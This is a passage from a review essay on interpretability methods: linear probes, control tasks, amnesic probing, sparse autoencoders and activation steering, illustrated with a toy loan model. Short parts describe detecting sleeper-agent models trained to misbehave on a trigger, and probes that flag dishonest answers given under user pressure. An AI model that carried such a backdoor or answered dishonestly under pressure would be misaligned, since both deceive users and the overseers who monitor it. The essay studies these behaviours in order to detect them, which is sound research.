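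Income, by contrast, drives the score but can't be fully recovered from the hidden layer, because the first layer passes on only the difference between income and debt. Someone with income 3 and debt 2 has the same h1 as someone with income 5 and debt 4. If they also live in the same kind of district, no probe on the hidden layer can tell them apart. A probe can therefore fail at one layer even though the model depends on the property. Barez and colleagues add that low accuracy doesn't prove that the layer lacks the information, since a more flexible probe might find it.

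A probe can predict a property with high accuracy even if the model does not represent that property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories, which may succeed because the activations identify each word and the probe learns that "table" is usually a noun.

### Whether the model or the probe did the work

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

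They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. High selectivity suggests that the probe relies on something besides memorization. The table shows their results for ELMo's first layer, with accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
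| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes have almost the same accuracy, but the large one could learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy, which suggests that the extra units had mostly added capacity for memorising. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also helped limit memorising. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

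Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make words easier to identify. Probes reached 96.3% accuracy even on a network with untrained layers on top of ELMo's word representations, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that the model learned any grammar from training.

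*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticized the control task because the ideal model for it is "a pure memorizer". The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same random tag, so a probe has no reason to consider context. There is also a more basic problem with asking whether activations contain some piece of information. They can't contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself does, and the sentence already contains the evidence for its parts of speech. But a network can make that information easier to extract.

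*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) directly measures how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Suppose two people have the same activations, and one has to send the other the correct labels. The description length is the number of bits this takes, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of words takes many bits to describe, so memorising adds to the description length even when it makes the probe more accurate. The method also avoids the search for a suitable probe size that Hewitt and Liang needed.

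*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity ranked probes misleadingly. It replaced the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model. This method reached 74% accuracy on random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones, so by Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective method tested. The paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. It concluded that one cannot attribute success on random tags to the probe alone, because some of the ability to learn them may come from the model.

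Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections, usually adapting them to the experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer if copied into another run. Earlier positions in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gave all activations from a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control. Barez and colleagues recommend routinely reporting control tasks, using the simplest adequate probe and repeating the experiment with different random seeds.

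### Removing what the probe found

A perfectly selective probe still wouldn't show that the model uses the property. To test for that, researchers have to intervene on the activations.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from a model's activations and measured how much worse the model then did its job. If w is the direction that a linear probe uses, the edited activations are:

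h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) × w

This subtracts the part of h that lies along w. For the postcode probe, w is (0, 1), so the refused applicant's activations change from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The score stays at 1, which correctly suggests that the model doesn't use the postcode.

Removing one direction is rarely enough to erase a property from a large model's activations, because a new probe can often find the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, removes its directions, and repeats until new probes do no better than guessing the most common label. They applied it to BERT, a language model from 2018, and tested how well BERT could still predict words.

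The experiment had two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, to check whether the damage came from losing this property rather than from losing that many directions. The second restored the property by supplying its correct labels, then retrained the final step of the model. If performance recovered, the missing property was enough to account for the damage.

Removing information that a probe could detect did not always harm word prediction. A probe could identify coarse parts of speech (12 categories) with 92% accuracy, and removing this information cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while random removal left it at 90%. A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for guessing, but removing that information raised word prediction accuracy by 0.2 points. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation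 with the damage from removal, although six cases are too few to establish much about probing in general.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it does so at an earlier stage, much as the loan model uses income before the hidden layer. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find. When they removed coarse parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, so the rest of the network could recover most of the information.

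*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025), a later replication, found a more serious problem. It repeated the experiment for three of the six properties and compared INLP with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per category, running from the average activation of all other categories to that category's average. LEACE also removes few directions and provably leaves no linear information about the property. The table shows BERT's word prediction accuracy after information about fine-grained parts of speech (45 categories) was removed. Accuracy was 94% before removal.

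| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removing the property | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| INLP, replication | 765 | 15% | 5% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65% | 94% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71% | 94% |

BERT's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 765 directions leaves almost nothing. In the replication, random removal did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT used those two. The newer methods passed both controls. The original conclusion about parts of speech therefore stands, but the effect is much smaller than the first study suggested. The replication didn't cover phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning either alternative.

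Even a precise method can mislead when properties are correlated. Suppose half of the lender's applicants are like the approved one, (5, 2, 0), and half are like the refused one, (3, 2, 1). Their hidden activations are (3, 0) and (1, 1), so mean projection removes the direction (−2, 1). Both kinds of applicant end up with activations of (0.6, 1.2) and a score of 0.6, and the lender refuses everyone, so the model appears to have relied on the postcode. Returning the correct postcode labels doesn't expose the mistake, because the postcode determines the original score in this population. To expose it, the researcher would need applicants whose incomes don't depend on their postcodes.

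Barez and colleagues note that unchanged performance doesn't prove that a property is unused, because the model may hold a second copy or compute the same result another way. As a complementary test, they describe a form of activation swapping that copies only the part of the activation along the probe's directions. If the output changes accordingly, the model uses that part.

Papers on these tests can also be confusing to compare because they use "selectivity" in different senses. For Hewitt and Liang, it is a property of a probe. Elazar and colleagues use it for their check with the correct labels, and warn readers not to confuse the two. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), selectivity measures how little an intervention changes other properties, and completeness measures how thoroughly it changes the intended one. The paper combines the two measures by their harmonic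 mean, because an intervention that does nothing would score perfectly on selectivity alone.

### Encoded but unused in newer models

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found the same gap in models much larger than BERT. The researchers examined whether four language models encode the broader category a concept belongs to. Linear methods recovered the category from all four, with accuracy between about 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the model and subject. The researchers then tested whether the directions these methods found controlled the models' word predictions. Two Llama models did fairly well on both measures. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often decodable, but the directions had little influence on the output.

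A model can give a wrong answer while the right one is decodable from its activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) collected trials in which a model chose the wrong value from several candidates. A linear probe on the final layer identified the correct value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The paper describes the information as "present but not used". However, the researchers trained the probe on these same kinds of errors, so the probe may combine information in a way that the model never learned to.

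*Beyond Decodability* reports a case similar to the postcode, in which a probe on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy but the speech sounds with only 70.3%. The higher accuracy doesn't mean that voices play a larger role in the model than sounds do. The paper proposes an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from a list of properties, to estimate how much each property shapes them. This measures a property's prominence better, but it still doesn't test whether the model uses the property. For example, an encoding probe would give the postcode a large share of the loan model's layer, because the postcode completely accounts for one of the two hidden units.

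### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Researchers train this small network to reconstruct each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, often with tens of thousands of entries. Each entry, called a latent, is a candidate internal feature. People or language models examine which texts activate it and give it a name, such as "mentions of living rooms". For the loan model, a good SAE might return one latent for the margin after debt and one for the postcode, without showing that the model does not use the postcode. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) treats SAEs as unsupervised probes that are open to the older criticisms of probing, including the lack of causal evidence.

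SAEs can help show which parts of a probe matter to the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and broke it down into SAE latents. The researchers ranked the latents by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's behaviour. The top latents in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked high only for matching the probe and 1% for random ones. A probe's weights therefore don't identify what the model uses, even when the probe works well.

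Many researchers hoped that SAE latents would also make better inputs for probes than raw activations, because each latent should correspond to a meaningful concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 datasets, including small and mislabelled ones, where better inputs should help most. Probes built on SAE latents beat the best ordinary method on only 2.2% of the datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use latents from the whole text instead of just its last token, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use the whole text too.

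For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but hardly responded to French translations, so its name was too broad. The SAEs did reveal flaws in some datasets, such as a collection of human and AI-written texts in which the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. But an ordinary probe led to the same discovery.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests of kinds missing from the training data. Partly for this reason, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* provides some evidence in favor of SAEs. It describes probes that detect personal data in text for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. After training on synthetic examples, the SAE-based probes worked much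 better on real data than other probes. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and tested only one task, so the results from the 113 datasets deserve more weight.

These comparisons test SAEs as aids to classification, which is only one use for them. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in reply to the DeepMind team that even an SAE that separated activations perfectly into human concepts might not improve a probe. With enough clean labels, a probe can find a good direction without an SAE. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted where a physics model's reconstructions would go wrong, although no single SAE latent passed the researchers' tests for that task. They use the probe to measure how well a concept can be predicted, and the SAE to isolate pieces that people can inspect.

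### Whether probing explains anything

The case for counting probing as explainability research is that it shows what a model represents, which behaviour alone often can't reveal. If the lender sent the hidden activations to a partner company and promised that they contained no location data, a probe would show that the promise was false, even though the score ignores the postcode. *Beyond Decodability* makes the same point about speech models that store a speaker's identity, and Barez and colleagues list audits for sensitive information among the appropriate uses of probing.

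A probe doesn't explain individual decisions, so hearing that the postcode is decodable wouldn't tell the refused applicant why they were refused. Permutation importance has the same limitation, and few people would exclude it from explainability for that reason. Probing studies also rarely have an intended user, and much of the work on grammar was read by other researchers. That seems a poor reason to exclude them, since someone may later use the same result, for example in a privacy audit.

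A better objection is that a probe may pick up information that has no effect on any output, whereas permutation importance at least describes how the model's performance depends on an input. Zhong defines explainability as giving an account of a model's output, which excludes probing alone. Probing fits more easily under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, which covers clarifying a model's internal functions. Amnesic probing fits both definitions because it connects the probed property to what the model does. A reviewer who adopts the narrower definition should therefore check whether the researchers in a probing study intervened on the model. Barez and colleagues draw a similar line when they decide which probing studies to call mechanistic.

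### Probes that only raise an alarm

Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes how probing went from a diagnostic technique to a way to monitor models for misuse and deception. Rakuten uses probes to filter out personal data before further processing, which doesn't require anyone there to learn anything about the model. According to Goodfire, these probes cost 15 to 500 times less than having a language model check the same text, with comparable performance.

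A detector can work well without identifying the model's reasons. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as a particular year. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from the average difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The detector's AUC was above 0.99, so it almost always scored a triggered case higher than a normal one. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that triggered and normal activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the detector's success isn't evidence that the model uses the particular direction the detector relies on.

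Marks would not count such work as interpretability. He argues that a probe is "a non-interp baseline" if researchers use it only as a classifier and do nothing with the direction it finds. This seems right for the Rakuten system, because its filter would serve its purpose just as well with a text-only classifier that was as accurate and as cheap to run. But the finding that a speech model's activations identify the speaker depends on the probe using those activations, so a classifier that used the recording instead couldn't support it.

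Detectors of dishonesty are harder to categorize. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from as few as one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples improved the AUC by about 0.05 on both tasks, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Unlike spam, which is a property of the email, dishonesty is a property of the model, so for the dishonesty task they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly under neutral conditions. They then examined its answers under pressure, for example after a user wrote that their boss believed something false and that the assistant had to agree.

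If the honesty probe raised an alarm, an overseer would learn that the model's answer probably differs from the one it would otherwise give. This information is about the model in a single case and has an obvious user, so the first two objections to probing don't apply. But it doesn't explain what led to the answer. A reviewer could reasonably include the study if the rule covers any claim about a model's internal state, and exclude it if the rule requires an account of how the output arose. Under either rule, the researchers would need to show that the probe responds to dishonesty and not to something that accompanies it, such as the wording used to pressure the model.

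## Representation engineering: changing a model through its activations

In representation engineering, researchers find patterns in a model's activations and alter them to change its behaviour. For example, if they suspect that a direction in a language model's activations corresponds to politeness, they can add it to the activations and check whether the replies become more polite. Elazar and colleagues also changed activations in their amnesic probing experiments, but to learn whether BERT used a particular property. Many people who change activations only want the model to behave differently, so it is less obvious that their work explains anything.

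### Reading and control

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed studying patterns across a whole layer of a network instead of starting from single neurons and their connections. They divide the work into representation reading, which locates the pattern that accompanies a concept such as happiness, and representation control, which changes that pattern.

The basic method for reading representations, linear artificial tomography (LAT), typically needs between 5 and 128 short texts. To find a direction for happiness, researchers insert each text into a template and ask the model to consider how much happiness the text contains. They record the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), pair them up, and subtract one member of each pair from the other. They then compute the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which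 the differences vary most. This direction, v, is the reading vector, and the dot product h·v scores the activations h for happiness. A reading vector works like a linear probe, but researchers can find it without labels. They need a few labelled examples only to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction means "happy".

Zou and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. By the standard measure, which takes the answer to which a model assigns the highest probability, three Llama 2 chat models were right 32% of the time on average. Choosing answers with reading vectors for truthfulness raised accuracy to between 57% and 61%, depending on the texts used to find the vectors. The researchers concluded that the models often give answers they internally represent as false. The evidence does not establish this, because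 a reading vector, like a probe, may combine information in a way that the model never does. Asking the models to rate the truth of each answer also raised accuracy, to 47%, so the standard measure accounts for part of the gap.

A reading vector can also capture the wrong concept. For example, instructing a model to be honest might activate a representation of "the human wants me to be honest" instead of "I will be honest" (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*).

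Zou and colleagues accept that reading activations alone provides only correlations, and describe three further kinds of experiment. Manipulation strengthens or suppresses the pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. Termination removes the pattern to see whether the behaviour depends on it, as in amnesic probing. Recovery removes the concept entirely and then restores only the identified pattern, to see whether that is enough to produce the behaviour.

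The simplest way to control a model is to add the reading vector to its activations for every input. Zou and colleagues got much better results with a contrast vector, which they computed by running the same input with two opposing prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Because this takes extra computation for every input, they also developed LoRRA, which trains small added weight matrices to move the activations towards the same target.

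### Steering the loan model

A simple recipe for making a model more polite has five steps:

1. Collect examples of polite text and of text that is not polite.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the mean activations of the second set from those of the first to get the steering vector v.
4. On new inputs, replace the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength.
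5. Compare the replies with and without the change.

In symbols:

v = mean(h for polite text) − mean(h for other text)

h′ = h + αv

The refused loan applicant, (3, 2, 1), has the activations h = (1, 1). Adding the vector (1, 0) changes them to (2, 1), which raises the score to 2 and turns the refusal into an approval, although the application is the same. Adding any multiple of (0, 1) leaves the score at 1, so changing h2 doesn't affect the decision, even though a probe can read the postcode perfectly from h2.

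Changing an activation is not always equivalent to changing an input. For the refused applicant, adding 1 to h1 has the same effect as one more unit of income. For the person with income 1 and debt 4, adding 1 to h1 raises the score from 0 to 1, but one more unit of income would leave the score at 0. That person would have to earn 5 to reach a score of 1.

The vector also depends on which examples are compared. A postcode vector made from the refused applicant and the approved one, (5, 2, 0), would be (−2, 1), the same misleading direction that mean projection removed. Adding it lowers the score, but only because the two applicants also differ in income. Comparing two people with the same income and debt but different postcodes gives (0, 1), which has no effect on the score. Zou and colleagues similarly recommend using pairs of texts that differ only in the target concept.

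### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons of ways to control a language model. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, the models had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into their replies. Another language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the instruction gets 0.

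The researchers also tested how well the methods detect a concept in text. The table gives detection as AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
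| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the probe's direction was less than half as effective for steering. This may be because a probe can become more accurate by cancelling out unrelated variation, so its weights need not point along the direction the model uses.

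Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference in means scored about 0.24 on both. Prompting's advantage may therefore be even larger on today's leading models, which are much bigger than either.

Wehner and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a survey of more than 130 papers. They counted 18 comparisons in which representation engineering controlled a model better than prompting and 7 in which it did worse. Against fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, it did better in 18 comparisons, equally well in 3 and worse in 5. They warn that most of these comparisons come from papers proposing a representation engineering method, which biases the results in that method's favour. For concrete topics like those in AxBench, a benchmark that tests all the methods on the same concepts seems more reliable than this count.

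Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Wehner and colleagues count ReFT, the family of methods that includes LoReFT, as representation engineering, while Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning. If LoReFT is counted as representation engineering, then representation engineering beats the remaining fine-tuning methods in AxBench but still loses to prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because the automatically generated labels for their latents were often poor. They matched latents to topic tags on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums and kept the 50 best matches per forum after filtering. With these new labels, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but remained behind prompting. However, that LoRA score was measured on the original concepts. Prompting also improved with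 the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. The study shows that better labels improve steering with sparse autoencoders, but leaves open whether it can match fine-tuning.

### Unreliable effects and side effects

Wehner and colleagues report that a steering vector that works on average can still move some replies in the wrong direction, and that researchers often find concepts they cannot steer at all. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examined 36 datasets, each with 250 pairs of prompts for finding a vector and 500 other prompts for testing it. The vectors worked best when the difference in activations between the two prompts pointed in roughly the same direction for every pair. In the least steerable datasets, these differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to their average, so the average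 may not correspond to anything in the model.

Steering can also have unintended effects on a model's behaviour. In one case that Wehner and colleagues cite, making a model more aware of gender increased its biases about age. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures such effects systematically. For each prompt, it fits a line to the ratings of one behaviour as the steering of another increases. The slopes form a table that shows how each intervention affects each behaviour. Not every steering vector reliably changed its target behaviour.

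Stronger steering also usually makes a model's replies worse in other ways. In AxBench, every method produced replies that followed instructions less well as the steering strength increased. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) therefore evaluates steering with 15 metrics, including language quality, general abilities and reliability, and compares each result with the unsteered model's. According to Wehner and colleagues, steering several concepts at once tends to weaken the intended effects and do more damage, and vectors found from short answers may not work on long ones.

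### From control to understanding

Many researchers treat successful steering as evidence that they have understood something about the model. The argument has four premises:

1. A vector separates the activations for texts that express a concept from those for texts that do not.
2. Adding the vector changes the model's output as one would expect if it represented the concept.
3. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the vector caused the change.
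4. A vector would be unlikely to have this effect unless the model itself used that direction to represent the concept.

The conclusion is that researchers have found how the model represents the concept. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) draw this kind of inference in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, where they say that predictable changes in the output confirm that a network uses a representation in its decisions and does not just encode a correlation. Zou and colleagues claim only that a reading method deserves more trust if it also enables control.

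The third premise is representation engineering's main advantage over probing, because a probe alone cannot show that anything affects the output. The unreliable results above count against the second premise for some vectors, but it holds for many others. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise.

**Many vectors can have the same effect.** Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, derive this from a linear approximation. For small changes, steering alters the output by about αJv, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) gives the rate at which each output responds to each activation. If some other vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then v + u has the same effect as v:

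J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

In the loan model, J is (1, 0), so (1, 0) and (1, 5) raise the score equally. A researcher who had found the second vector might think that the postcode caused most of the increase.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested two language models on five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding random directions at right angles to a steering vector had a negligible effect on the traits. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet the model's outputs scored about the same. However, this test compares the two steered models with each other, so two vectors that both barely worked would also count as equivalent.

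The mathematical argument shows only that part of a steering vector can have no effect. All the equivalent vectors share the part that does have an effect, which in the loan model is a positive amount of h1. The approximation also depends on the input, so a direction that has no effect for one prompt may matter for another. Wehner and colleagues cite a result that is harder to dismiss. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that steer a model towards writing code. The model may have many representations of coding, or many of the vectors may work through something the model doesn't normally use.

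**Steering can push activations outside their normal range.** Suppose the lender's score had an extra term, max(0, h2 − 1). For real applicants, h2 is always 0 or 1, so the term is zero and the postcode never affects a decision. But if a researcher adds 1 to the refused applicant's h2, the term becomes 1, the score rises to 2, and the model approves the loan through a mechanism that no real applicant could trigger.

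*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation vector. It uses a generative model to move the steered activations back towards normal ones while preserving the concept. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the loss of ability from steering in a similar way. It assumes that normal activations lie on or near a manifold, a limited set of points, and that the later layers become less reliable as steering moves the activations away from it.

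*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied this with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Wehner and colleagues mention evidence that some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. A straight line from Monday to Thursday would cut across that circle, through points that correspond to no day. Steering along straight lines in the experiments produced outputs far from the model's normal ones, while steering along the curve moved the answers smoothly from one day to the next. This supports a version of the argument, because an intervention that follows the shape of the activations tracks the model's normal behaviour. The result also suggests that a single straight steering vector can misrepresent how a model stores a concept even when it changes the answer.

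Steering does not always do this damage. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) reports experiments on music-generating models. Steering only the layers that carried the concept reduced sound quality little or not at all at any strength tested, while steering all the layers made it worse. The objection is therefore stronger against some experiments than others, and researchers can partly answer it by reporting how far they moved the activations.

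**A successful edit does not necessarily show where the model stores information.** Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completed correctly. They first located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the words for the subject, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer completes "is in the city of" with "Seattle". The method then copies the original activations back into a few layers at a time and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

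The researchers then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights in a single layer, to test whether facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. Edits did not work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. In layer 6, which people usually edit with ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits succeeded in almost every layer, including layers where tracing had found little information about the fact.

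Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing identifies where information passes through the model, whereas editing tests where someone can override it. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. An edit could also reverse the loan model's refusal in several places. Changing the first layer's weight on debt, adding 1 to h1, or doubling the last layer's weight on h1 would each work, but none of these edits shows that the model "stores" the refusal at that point. The experiments by Hase and colleagues covered short factual statements and two language models, so the findings may not apply to concepts such as tone.

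In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best edit to a language model's activations at given places and found that edits at random places could be as effective as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour.

These objections still allow the weaker conclusion that the model's output depends on a direction when the activations along it take certain values. Researchers can strengthen this conclusion by keeping the change small, comparing the vector with random ones of the same length, and checking that the behaviour disappears when they remove the direction. They can also test a prediction more specific than the concept itself. In a study described by Wehner and colleagues, changing how a model that plays the board game Othello internally represents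 a square's colour also changed which moves it treated as legal. Predicting this required some knowledge of how the model uses the board, whereas a vector from cheerful texts could make replies more cheerful for many reasons.

### Fine-tuning as a test case

Fine-tuning also changes a model's activations and behaviour, but few people would say that a company explains a language model by fine-tuning it on polite replies to make it more polite. If successful control were enough for explainability, fine-tuning would qualify, and prompting would be the best explanation method tested in AxBench, because it steered models most effectively.

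Wehner and colleagues distinguish steering vectors from fine-tuning by saying that fine-tuning makes many small changes to weights without identifying what they mean, whereas a steering vector isolates one concept. This distinction fits the simple recipe, in which researchers find a direction and then test it, but it fits other methods called representation engineering less well. LoRRA fine-tunes extra weights, although it takes its target from the activations. AxBench also tested a steering vector trained with the same objective as ordinary fine-tuning, which is to make the desired replies more probable. Researchers can train and use such a vector without knowing what it represents.

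Steering can be identical to changing the weights, since adding a fixed vector at one layer for every input is the same as changing the constants that the layer adds to its output. In the loan model, adding 1 to h1 for every applicant gives the same decisions as lowering the approval threshold from 2 to 1, which the lender would not call an explanation of its earlier refusals.

The same change to a model can serve either purpose, so the difference must come from what researchers claim and test. Fine-tuning could therefore contribute to explainability too. If a team predicted from a model's internals that retraining one layer would change the model's tone but not its grammar, and the prediction held, the experiment would be evidence about what that layer does.

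### Whether to separate reading from control

The case for counting only the reading half as explainability research is that reading leads to a claim about what a model represents, while control leads to a model that behaves differently. Wehner and colleagues define representation engineering by its aim of controlling behaviour, so under their definition finding a representation is mainly a step towards changing it. Zhong's definition of explainability requires an account of a model's output, so it would exclude a paper that reports only that a model's replies became more cheerful. Excluding control would also keep a review from filling up with papers on style, personality and task performance that draw no conclusions about how models work.

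The argument against excluding steering is that it can test whether a representation affects the model's output, which reading the representation cannot show. A review that included reading vectors but excluded steering would keep the study that found the postcode in h2 and omit the one that showed it had no effect. Many papers also combine reading and steering, and methods such as ReFT-r1 jointly train a single direction to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. Barez and colleagues treat representation engineering as a form of representation analysis but discuss steering vectors again among the safety applications, which suggests that the technique alone does not determine how to classify a paper.

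The second case is stronger for experiments that test a claim about the model. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production, but they value it for checking whether a latent's label is correct. For that reason, their study belongs in a review of explainability even though it uses a steering benchmark. There is much less reason to include a paper that tunes a vector for the best politeness score without explaining what the vector represents.

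Moshkovitz and colleagues make a related distinction by purpose. Their criticism of explainability research applies to methods meant to give particular people useful explanations, not to studies of model internals aimed at scientific understanding. A researcher may learn how a model works from a steering experiment that is of no use to a rejected applicant.

A reviewer may therefore have to treat identical interventions differently depending on their purpose. An auditor who adds 1 to h1 and then to h2 to find out which affects the lender's decisions is doing explainability research, but the lender is not if it adds 1 to h1 to approve more loans.

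## What the label "mechanistic interpretability" covers

An auditor who alters h1 and h2 to see which one affects the lender's decisions might call this work mechanistic interpretability and never use the word "explainability". Much of the research on model internals is now called mechanistic interpretability, including a good deal of probing and steering. A reviewer has to decide whether such work counts as explainability research, and authors disagree about what "mechanistic interpretability" means and which field it belongs to.

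Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as a post-hoc approach within explainable AI, tied to a particular type of model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also treat it as a branch of explainable AI, one that produces explanations for theorists rather than the general public. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a third kind of interpretability, alongside interpretability by design and post-hoc explanation. They argue that post-hoc methods may produce explanations that just happen to fit a model's behaviour, whereas mechanistic researchers try to recover structure that is already in the network. This distinction concerns the standard of evidence. But mechanistic researchers still apply separate methods to a trained model, so their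 work is post-hoc in the usual sense.

### Circuits and the origin of the name

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles that he and other OpenAI researchers began publishing in 2020. They studied image models, for which "interpretability" then mostly meant saliency maps. Researchers were growing sceptical of those maps, and Olah has confirmed that he wanted a name that set circuit analysis apart from them.

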